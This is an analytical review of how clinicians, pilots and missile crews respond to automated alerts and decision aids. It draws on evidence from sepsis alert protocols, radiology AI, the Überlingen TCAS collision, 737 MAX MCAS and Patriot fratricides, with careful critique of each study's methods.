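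A flow chart from Children's Healthcare of Atlanta (2022) sets out what happens after a screening tool raises a sepsis alert in the emergency department. The nurse calls the charge nurse, who runs the shift, "to report sepsis concern". The charge nurse finds the patient a room and texts a team, using a loud alert tone. The bedside nurse takes new vital signs and presents the patient to the team. A doctor then examines the patient and decides whether the findings suggest sepsis.

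By that point the alert has interrupted several people, and the nurse has reported a concern that they may not share. The nurse's duties would be the same whether a machine-learning model or a simple checklist set off this sequence.

Other hospitals let a nurse decide earlier. In a system described in *American Nurse*, a sepsis nurse reaches the bedside within 15 minutes of the trigger, and staff start the standard treatment only if that nurse confirms the patient meets the criteria. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received the alerts and chose whether to tell a doctor. They did so for about 55 percent of the alerts.

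| Where | Who receives the alert | What the protocol demands | Who can end the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Healthcare of Atlanta | A nurse | A team huddle and a doctor's examination | The doctor |
| Duke, Sepsis Watch | A nurse elsewhere in the hospital | A chart review and a phone call to the emergency doctor | The senior doctor |
| The hospital in American Nurse | A sepsis nurse | A bedside check within 15 minutes | The sepsis nurse |
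| The hospital in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* | A nurse | A decision on whether to tell a doctor | The nurse |
| Stanford | The patient's nurse and doctor | A joint huddle and checklist, with no set treatment | The nurse and doctor together |

A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong could stop it without a doctor's agreement in two of these hospitals, but not in Atlanta or at Duke. This difference is unrelated to the model's accuracy. Staff may also disagree about what their protocol requires. At UC Davis Medical Center, a nurse and the hospital disagreed about whether a blood test was compulsory after a sepsis alert, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

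One drawback of letting nurses cancel alerts is that doctors get no chance to disagree, as happened with the 45 percent of alerts that nurses didn't pass on. Making the call compulsory interrupts more people, but it also makes calling easier for a timid nurse, who can say that the rules require it.

### The nurses who phoned for Sepsis Watch

Duke's earlier automatic warnings of deterioration had tired staff without improving patients' outcomes, so the hospital sent Sepsis Watch's warnings to its rapid response nurses, who help with emergencies on all the wards. The nurses monitored the emergency department's patients on a tablet. When the system flagged a patient as having sepsis or being at high risk, a nurse read the chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk. Patients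 went onto the treatment list only after the attending physician had confirmed the diagnosis.

The doctors formally kept all their authority, but the calls required nurses to question senior doctors they had previously had very little contact with. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the system disrupted working relationships at Duke and how the nurses did most of the work to repair them. The nurses managed the professional hierarchy and put emotional effort into presenting risk scores tactfully. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this work.

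*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with seven emergency doctors and eight of the nurses. One nurse described a typical call. The nurse greeted the doctor, mentioned the patient's cough and the tests already done, to show that this wasn't a cold call, and then asked, "Are you thinking sepsis?" Kirwan's aviation experts wanted a cockpit assistant to raise its concerns in much the same way.

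Another nurse thought telling a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well", because the doctors didn't know the nurses or work in the same place as them. Nurses also said they often waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call. The delay is understandable, but it uses up some of the time an early warning is supposed to gain.

The doctors had reasons to be impatient. One said that every call disrupted their work. A doctor, possibly the same one, had noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, was reliably followed by a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The developers had deliberately included tests and treatments that suggest a doctor is already worried, because these improve the predictions. A nurse could therefore phone a doctor about an infection the doctor already suspected. Such calls probably make doctors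 pay less attention to later ones.

According to one nurse, some doctors also worried early on that they could be sued for malpractice if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. The later experiments with mock jurors suggest that this worry had some basis.

Sepsis Watch got nurses to speak to senior doctors more often. But the software flagged the patients and the protocol required the calls, so the calls are weak evidence of whether nurses became more willing to raise their own concerns. A nurse worried about a patient with a low score has no script to follow or rule to cite. Sandhu and colleagues didn't examine such cases. The callers also weren't the patients' bedside nurses, who would be most likely to notice something the model had missed.

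Some of the researchers had helped to build the system, and Elish also co-wrote the developers' own account. Department leaders invited the 15 interviewees, 4 of whom had helped to design the system. These ties gave the researchers good access, but staff may have softened their criticism. Bailey and colleagues (2020) reported broadly similar findings after observing two English hospitals introduce an algorithm for kidney injury. They found that the work of coordinating around the algorithm could hide the work of caring for patients.

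Duke made an unusual effort to get staff to accept the calls. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the doctors. It also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and presented Sepsis Watch as a tool to support staff. Nurses might be much less willing to phone doctors at a hospital that adopted the software without building those relationships.

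### When radiologists could question the machine

Sepsis Watch led two people to discuss a prediction. Radiologists often assess an AI's opinion alone, so whether they challenge it depends more on what they can check than on the risk of offending someone. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching the radiologists diagnose over 1,000 cases.

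In all three departments, radiologists reached their own conclusion before looking at the AI's result, which they were free to reject. The AI's results differed from theirs in most of the observed cases and never came with an explanation. Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly used the AI's results.

These radiologists worked from CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices. When the AI marked a spot they hadn't flagged, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist checked three such marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this *AI interrogation*, although the radiologists were examining the scans because they couldn't question the AI itself.

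In breast imaging, radiologists spent less than three minutes on each case and saw over 100 patients a day. Their AI marked many spots that they had already judged harmless, such as old scars. They usually glanced at these marks and moved on, and one said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

The third department estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook. The radiologists worked in whole years, so AI results such as 11 years and 8 months baffled them. When they disagreed with a result, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds. The tool's algorithm could have mapped the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to its result, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature.

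Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists question an AI's results when doing so reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when their images are rich enough. Seniority doesn't explain the difference between departments, and neither does enthusiasm, since attitudes to AI were similar in all three. But the study can't separate the remaining explanations, because it covered only three departments, each with a different tool. The breast radiologists may simply have had a worse tool.

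The researchers also couldn't tell whether dismissing the results harmed patients, because they lacked long-term health records. They warn that professionals who don't interrogate an AI will either ignore it or accept it blindly, but nearly all their examples from the breast and bone-age departments involve ignoring it. The nursing students in the Ohio experiment, by contrast, followed misleading predictions. One likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists, like the doctors in Festor's mock ward round, had formed their own judgments before seeing the AI's.

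When a radiologist dismisses a false mark made by an AI tool, nobody else learns of it. In the United States, an approved medical AI can't keep learning from its users, so only a vendor update can correct it. A tool that mistakes scars for tumours will therefore keep doing so unless somebody complains. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists made diagnoses but did not measure whether they reported the tool's errors.

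### One alert for the nurse and the doctor

The hospital at Stanford tried to make it easier for nurses and doctors to talk to each other. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the study plan, explains that doctors moved between many units while each nurse mostly stayed on one. The hospital therefore sent the alert to the patient's nurse and doctor at the same time and told them to hold a short huddle. They used a checklist to look for reasons the patient might be getting worse and considered what they could do to prevent it. The protocol did not require any particular treatment.

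With this arrangement, the nurse doesn't have to make the awkward decision to start the conversation. The hospital has already asked both people to talk, which lowers the personal downside of speaking up in the earlier inequality. They can still conclude that the alert is wrong.

Gallo and colleagues evaluated the programme with a *regression discontinuity* design, which makes use of the fixed threshold. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is probably much like one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second patient's team gets an alert. The researchers fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and measured the gap where the lines meet it:

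effect = expected rate just above 65 − expected rate just below 65

Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 patients stayed on the four units that used the alert, and 963 of them had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The outcome was the share of patients who had a cardiac arrest, moved to intensive care or needed the hospital's rapid response team. The alert reduced this share by 10.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

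Before the programme began, the researchers found no such gap at 65, which supports the idea that the programme caused the later gap. But the result is fragile, because the confidence interval included zero when they added patients more than 9 points from the threshold. It also included zero when they added deaths to the outcome, which gave an estimated reduction of 7.0 points. The method measures the benefit only for patients with scores near 65, and it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the huddle.

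One outcome, calls to the rapid response team, is ambiguous as a measure of speaking up. These calls are among the strongest ways for a nurse to insist that a patient needs help, yet the researchers counted them as a bad outcome. Fewer calls could mean that fewer patients became seriously ill, or that nurses who had already raised their worry in a huddle felt less need to call. The researchers didn't record who spoke in the huddles or whether nurses disagreed with doctors more often.

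Staff had even more discretion in a more recent trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026). Doctors received alerts inviting them to review the treatment of 2,906 ward patients, but they didn't have to do so. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours. About 15 of them (1.06 percent) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 of the others (2.07 percent).

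The trial is weak evidence that a compulsory review would save lives, although these figures seem to suggest that staff were often wrong to leave an alert alone. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they formed the groups according to what staff did, not at random. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert may have ended up in the untreated group just because nobody had time to respond. Staff may also have been busier or less skilled on the wards where they responded less.

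### Turning nurses' worry into a score

Most sepsis alerts use vital signs and laboratory results, according to *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*. CONCERN, a warning system from Columbia University, uses nurses' behaviour instead. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often and may write that the patient "seems off". The software looks for these patterns and rates the patient as high risk, at risk or no risk. Becker's Hospital Review reports that nurses at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston were hesitant to use CONCERN until hospital leaders assured them it was meant to support their judgement.

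Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN in a randomised trial, published in 2025 as *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. They assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to CONCERN or usual care, and followed more than 60,000 hospital stays. Patients on the CONCERN units had a 36 percent lower risk of death at any given time, and their stays were about 11 percent shorter. Their risk of an unplanned move to intensive care was 25 percent higher.

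The Stanford study counted a move to intensive care as a failure, but the CONCERN trial found more of these moves alongside fewer deaths, so some of them were probably timely rescues. This fits the idea that the system gets staff to act on worries sooner. The trial randomised whole units, which makes it much stronger evidence that the aid helps patients than a comparison of staff who chose to respond with those who didn't.

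It is harder to know whether CONCERN helps nurses speak up or takes the place of speaking up. Suppose a junior nurse keeps going back to a patient but doesn't dare to phone the doctor. The nurse's visits raise a score that the doctor can see, and if the nurse does phone, the score supports what the nurse says. Patricia Dykes, one of the researchers, has said that early warning systems like this can increase nurses' autonomy.

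But the score doesn't include the nurse's reasons. A doctor learns from it that nurses have been watching the patient closely, not that the patient has stopped recognising his wife. If nurses come to assume that the software will pass on their worries, they may call doctors less often, and doctors would then miss the reasons, which are the most useful part of the message.

The score also depends on nurses having time to check on patients and record what they find. On a short-staffed night shift, a nurse who is very worried about a patient may be able to visit only twice. If the score stays low as a result, the doctor could use it to dismiss the nurse's concern. Nurses might also learn to raise a score by making extra notes, which would be an indirect way of speaking up and would make the score less reliable.

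The trial measured patient outcomes, so it can't show which of these effects is larger. Researchers could find out by comparing how often nurses phone doctors on units with and without CONCERN, especially about patients with low scores. If nurses called less often about those patients on units with CONCERN, the system would be replacing some of the nurses' own warnings.

Scores can also help nurses with decisions that are already theirs to make and don't require anyone to contradict a doctor. Nurses used risk information from CHARTwatch, a Canadian deterioration alert, to decide how to monitor patients and who should look after them, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review.

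### Whether staff still catch errors

The right to overrule an aid is useful only if staff notice its mistakes. One of the few field studies to count harmful advice took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used an aid based on a large language model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) report in *From model failure to system harm* that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits. Of these recommendations, 67 (58 percent) appeared in the final notes.

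In Festor's simulation, doctors let through only 17 percent of unsafe doses. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Festor's doses were extreme, while the Kenyan errors arose naturally and were probably harder to spot. Some clinicians might also have written the same thing without the aid. Still, most of the harmful advice got into the notes even though the Kenyan clinicians had the final say.

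The aid also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits, slightly more than the number in which it gave harmful advice. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how many patients' treatment failed within 14 days, and researchers attributed no serious harm to the aid. Harmful advice can therefore get past clinicians' checks fairly often without making patients measurably worse off on average, and the lack of measurable harm may make people less likely to investigate.

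Staff may become worse at catching errors as they get used to an aid. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). The centres had begun using AI that highlights possible adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

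Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so the drop doesn't reflect beginners failing to learn.

The study was observational, so other changes over those months, such as differences between the patients, could explain part of the drop. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, which might be easier to reverse. A longer study could distinguish these explanations by measuring each doctor's detection rate repeatedly, including after a period without AI.

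Either explanation would fit Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, since doctors who find fewer growths on their own are less likely to notice one that the AI has missed. But the Polish study didn't test whether doctors corrected the AI. Doctors may also respond less to the AI's correct warnings over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which responses to repeated prompts declined over a sequence of colonoscopies.

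### Fewer incident reports in Peru

Only one of these field studies gives figures for incident reports. *Perception of Patient Safety and Error Reduction* (Alegre-Ortiz, Torres Tuanama and Prado Espinoza, 2026) compared 80 nurses at two public hospitals in Peru. For 12 weeks, 40 nurses used an AI aid that warned of medication errors and deteriorating patients and reminded them of treatment protocols. The other 40 worked as before.

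| Measure | AI group, before | AI group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' own rating of their errors | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Perceived patient safety | 68.3 | 89.7 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Adverse events in hospital incident reports | 64 | 30 | 52 | 50 |

The improvements are very large, but the study's sampling makes them hard to interpret. The researchers selected the 80 nurses from a pool of 160 instead of drawing them at random, and required at least two years' experience and basic digital skills. This left out some of the nurses most likely to struggle with the aid. The study is also closer to a comparison of two hospitals than of 80 nurses, because all the nurses who used the aid worked at the same hospital. A new manager or a safety campaign there could have produced the same pattern.

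The nurses with the aid also received eight hours of training and continuing help from a support team. They knew the system they were testing was meant to reduce errors, which may have encouraged them to report fewer. Alegre-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge the risks from self-reporting and the lack of randomisation, and say they did not have formal approval from a research ethics committee.

There is also a mistake in the statistics. For the AI group's safety ratings, the paper gives standard deviations of 5.9 and 6.4 and a test statistic (*t*) of 9.14, ignoring the sign. With 40 nurses measured twice, the standard deviation of the changes can't exceed 5.9 + 6.4 = 12.3, so *t* must be at least

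(89.7 − 68.3) × √40 / 12.3 ≈ 11.0

At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong. The error is another reason not to rely on the size of the effect, though it doesn't show that the aid failed.

The researchers used the incident reports to check the nurses' own accounts, and treated the fall in reports from 64 to 30 (47 percent of the earlier level) as a fall in harm. But both measures depend on staff being willing to admit errors, so both could fall even if the number of errors stayed the same. If the true number of events fell by the same proportion as reports, staff reported the same share of events as before. If events fell by only a third, that share fell by about 30 percent (0.47 / 0.67 ≈ 0.70). If events fell by 70 percent, it rose by more than half.

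## Accident investigations and operating records in aviation and air defence

Pilots and missile crews have worked for decades with machines that advise or overrule them, much longer than hospitals have used AI alerts. Most of these machines follow rules written by engineers rather than using machine learning, but they provide the longest record of trained crews deciding whether to obey a machine. Investigators have reconstructed some of those decisions second by second.

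### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is on a collision course. Regulators also call it ACAS. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, explains that the unit on each aircraft sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From the replies it works out their distance and closing speed, and then the time left until they are closest, called *tau*. In the simplest case,

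tau = distance / closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, crews using the collision avoidance system TCAS hear "traffic, traffic" when the estimated time to closest approach with another aircraft falls below 48 seconds. This traffic advisory is a cue to look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre. At 35 seconds the crew gets a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The designers assumed that pilots would respond at once, without asking air traffic control.

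### The last minute at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone while a colleague rested, was responsible for both and was also guiding a late arrival on a second screen. The visual collision warning and the main telephone system were off because of maintenance work.

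The timeline comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account, and the FAA's case study.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | Busy with the late arrival |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | Starts to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the captain begins | |
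| 33 | A co-pilot points out the advisory; the captain says the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| About 20 | | | Tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is on its right, when it is on the left |
| 13 | | Reports a "TCAS descent" | Misses the report because of another radio call |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb; the co-pilot points this out | Still descending | |
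| 0 | Collision | Collision | |

All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's co-pilot twice said "It says climb" and questioned the captain's decision by asking "Descend?" The co-pilot sat behind the other pilots and had no official duties on the flight. The BFU described a large difference in authority between the captain and the rest of the crew, and judged that the co-pilot's remarks weren't assertive enough to make the captain reconsider. The captain was qualified to teach crew resource management, but the co-pilot had never been trained in it.

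The Tupolev's co-pilot, like the Swiss hospital staff who pointed to the ventilator, had a machine to support the objection, but the crew still followed the controller, who sounded urgent. The objection may have had a brief effect. Three seconds after the co-pilot first mentioned the advisory, the pilot at the controls pulled back, and the descent stopped steepening. The controller then repeated the instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again.

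The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. According to the FAA, they would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would also have worked if TCAS had not intervened, since the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

### Why pilots now follow the machine over the controller

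Before the collision, pilots had contradictory guidance on whether to obey TCAS or the controller, and each crew roughly followed what it had learned. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority. One part of the Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, while another prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. The Boeing's operator had based its training on FAA guidance to respond to an advisory immediately.

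The danger of conflicting instructions had been clear since January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, when a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The crew obeyed, although their collision-avoidance system had advised them to climb and the other aircraft was descending on its own system's advice. The 747's crew avoided a collision by diving suddenly, which seriously injured nine people. Japan's investigators recommended that pilots always follow the system's advisories, but according to the FAA, the recommendation came a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

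The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, strengthened its procedures for collision-avoidance advisories in November 2003. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the current UK rule. Pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

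This deliberately departs from the idea that a person should always have the final say, mainly because TCAS has better information. It updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than a controller's radar does, according to *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023), an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary. The Zurich controller also could not know what TCAS had advised unless a pilot reported it. Pilots are poorly placed to judge for themselves, especially at night. The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 365 metres a second, and neither crew could have judged the distance by eye until the last few seconds. FlightGlobal reported a safety notice instructing pilots to follow the advisory even when they could see another aircraft, because they might be looking at the wrong one.

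The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle keep the final decision, but said they had "no better basis" for that decision than TCAS. Pilots still have some legal authority, because the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. In practice, this authority is a narrow exception that the pilot has about half a minute to use.

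The argument for obeying TCAS applies less well to a hospital risk score. A nurse at the bedside often has information about the patient that the model lacks, and usually has more than 35 seconds to check. A doctor who rejects a score also doesn't disrupt a manoeuvre coordinated with someone else, as a pilot who rejects a TCAS instruction can. The rule to obey TCAS could also make it easier for a co-pilot to speak up, because a co-pilot who says "it says climb" can now point to a regulation that binds the captain as well.

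### How often pilots comply

Pilots often don't carry out TCAS advisories correctly, even though the rule is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, taken from a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Aircraft automatically transmit a message to the ground when TCAS issues an advisory, so the study didn't have to rely on pilots' reports.

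SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* gives the overall results for pilots' responses to TCAS resolution advisories, which were scored in two ways. Method A checked whether the aircraft had reached the required climb or descent rate. Method B also allowed for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change direction.

| | Method A, after 8 seconds | Method B, after 8 seconds | Method A, after 12 seconds | Method B, after 12 seconds |
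|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Flown in the opposite direction | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |

The large difference in opposite responses comes from the scoring. The standard assumption is that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet a minute, for a total of 8.1 seconds. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute needs twice as long to make the change, so it is still climbing slightly at eight seconds and reaches the required descent after 11.2 seconds. Method A could count this pilot as flying the wrong way, even though the pilot responded exactly as assumed.

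Pilots correctly followed only about 55 percent of advisories, even by the more forgiving method. The rest include responses that were too weak or too strong, so not all of them were refusals. Radar can't show whether a pilot rejected an advisory, reacted slowly or misjudged the manoeuvre. It also can't show what the crew said to each other.

Lack of practice is a plausible reason why crews sometimes don't follow TCAS advisories. The first edition of the study, described in *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), found one advisory every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, so almost all practice has to happen in a simulator. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots trained for some of the less common advisories only about 30 percent of the time. Among pilots involved in cases where a crew didn't follow an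 advisory, about 5 percent reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

Pilots may also see many advisories as unnecessary. Two-thirds of the advisories in the first edition told pilots to level off. TCAS often issues level-off advisories when two aircraft are quickly approaching assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart, even though the controller has separated them correctly. Pilots could come to assume that an advisory is usually a false alarm.

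Pilots' compliance with advisories seems to matter. In 2020 the researchers couldn't tell whether poor responses had made flights less safe, but in the 2022 edition they concluded that the vertical distance between aircraft increased when pilots followed advisories correctly and shrank when they responded incorrectly. Airline crews complied better than cargo, military and business jet crews.

It's unclear whether compliance is improving. An older EUROCONTROL study, covered by Fortune (2015), found that about 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, but changing how responses are scored can shift that figure far more than any real trend would. Airlines check their own crews' responses using flight recorder data, which is more precise than radar, but they seldom publish the results. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B to a shared data dashboard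 in 2025.

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents functions that link TCAS to the autopilot as a way to improve pilots' poor compliance rate. These functions leave less for the pilot to do, which should help with slow or clumsy responses, but they also turn an aid that gives instructions into one that acts unless the pilot stops it.

### A duty to report every advisory

TCAS has more authority over crews than most decision aids, and it also generates more reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) includes TCAS resolution advisories in its lists of events that staff must report, both for aircraft operations and for air traffic services, so pilots and controllers can each report the same event to the authorities.

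This arrangement avoids some of the problems with hospital incident reports. Nobody has to decide whether an advisory was harmful enough to report, and a pilot who followed one can report it without admitting wrongdoing. A pilot who flew the opposite way has more to fear from reporting, but the radar message and the controller's report make the event harder to hide.

Staff in Zurich had much less reason to report before the collision. BFU found that some controllers suspected management might use the internal reporting scheme to punish them, so it didn't work as a confidential way to find sources of error. In May 2001, the same controller had let two aircraft get too close while working without a second controller. The company held a 30-minute debriefing and kept no record of what was said. For years, it had tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night. According to *The Impact of Artificial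 Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Überlingen and a runway collision in Milan the year before convinced European air traffic organisations that procedures weren't enough. That change led to the questionnaire that Kirwan's experts later applied to AI assistants.

The United States used to require operators to report every advisory in Class A airspace, the high-altitude zone used by airliners. Since February 2016, it has required a report only if following the advisory was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision, according to AIN's *Class A Airspace ACAS Reporting Revised* (2016). This reduces paperwork on trivial advisories but requires someone to judge how serious each one was.

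Even when reporting is a strict duty, the number of reports isn't easy to interpret. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, said in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that the number of reported advisories had been higher since 2022 than in previous years. It suggested that more aircraft were flying with transponders switched on, which makes them visible to TCAS. If so, the rise doesn't mean that flying had become more dangerous or that people had become more willing to report. Regulators could check whether reporting had changed by dividing the number of reports by the number of advisories in the automatic radar messages. Most hospitals can't do this calculation for medication errors.

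### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS's successor, ACAS X, relies less on handwritten rules. Its developers start with a model of how aircraft are likely to move and assign a cost to each outcome. A collision costs a great deal, while an unnecessary alert or a change of advice costs much less. A computer then works backwards from the possible outcomes to calculate the expected cost of each action in each situation:

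*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s* is the current situation and *a* is a possible action, such as advising a climb or staying silent. *C* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the chance that the action leads to a new situation *s*′. The last term assumes that the system takes the lowest-cost action from then on. The developers store the results in a large table. In flight, the system estimates where the other aircraft is, allowing for uncertainty in its sensors, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

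Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the chance of collision is 3 percent without an alert and 0.5 percent with one, the expected penalty is 30 points without an alert and 15 with one, so the system alerts. If the chances are 0.5 and 0.1 percent, the expected penalties are 5 and 11 points, so the system does not alert.

ACAS X's logic is optimised using a model, so the system doesn't learn from the flights it is used on. But crews could find it harder to question than TCAS, because the reason for an advisory is in a table of numbers. A pilot who reports a strange advisory can describe what happened but probably can't say which assumption in the model was wrong.

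### The function that 737 MAX pilots didn't know about

Pilots knew about TCAS, but most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, software that Boeing added when it introduced the aircraft. The new model's larger engines sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down for nearly ten seconds, pause when the pilot corrected it, and start again five seconds later.

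Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a fault from the movement of the tail and turn off the electric motor with two switches, using a procedure they already knew.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, reconstructed the flight in its 2019 final report. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off and kept shaking for the whole flight, which normally warns of an imminent stall. After MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim software, had repeatedly pushed the nose down, the crew used the two switches that cut off electric trim and landed safely in Jakarta.

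The captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light about control pressure had come on. The entry didn't mention the shaking column or the two switches. Engineers in Jakarta cleaned some parts, ran tests and returned the aircraft to service. The next morning another crew took off with the same fault. Their captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The KNKT found that the missing details had made it harder for the engineers and the next crew to respond correctly.

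The captain had also filed an electronic safety report with the airline, saying that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction. Pilots knew about this older function, which also moves the tail. The captain had noticed what MCAS was doing but attributed it to the only system in the manual that seemed to fit. Without knowing that MCAS existed, the captain could not have reported a fault in it by name or questioned why it relied on one sensor. Boeing described MCAS to airlines within two weeks of the crash.

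Boeing's secrecy explains only part of the omission. Even without knowing about MCAS, the captain could have written down that the control column had shaken all the way to Jakarta and that the crew had turned off the electric trim. The shaking was a stall warning, and the European Commission lists its activation among the events that staff in Europe must report. An airline can ask crews to record every symptom and action, whether or not they understand the cause. Engineers may then recognise a fault that the crew couldn't name.

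### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew couldn't easily check with others. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

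The board found that the crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq, and hadn't taught them to spot false alarms. The board also thought the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they had a strong reason not to wait because they believed their own radar was the target.

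On April 2, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered a battery to make its launchers ready while the crew assessed what seemed to be an incoming missile. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved could have vetoed the launch but didn't realise they needed to.

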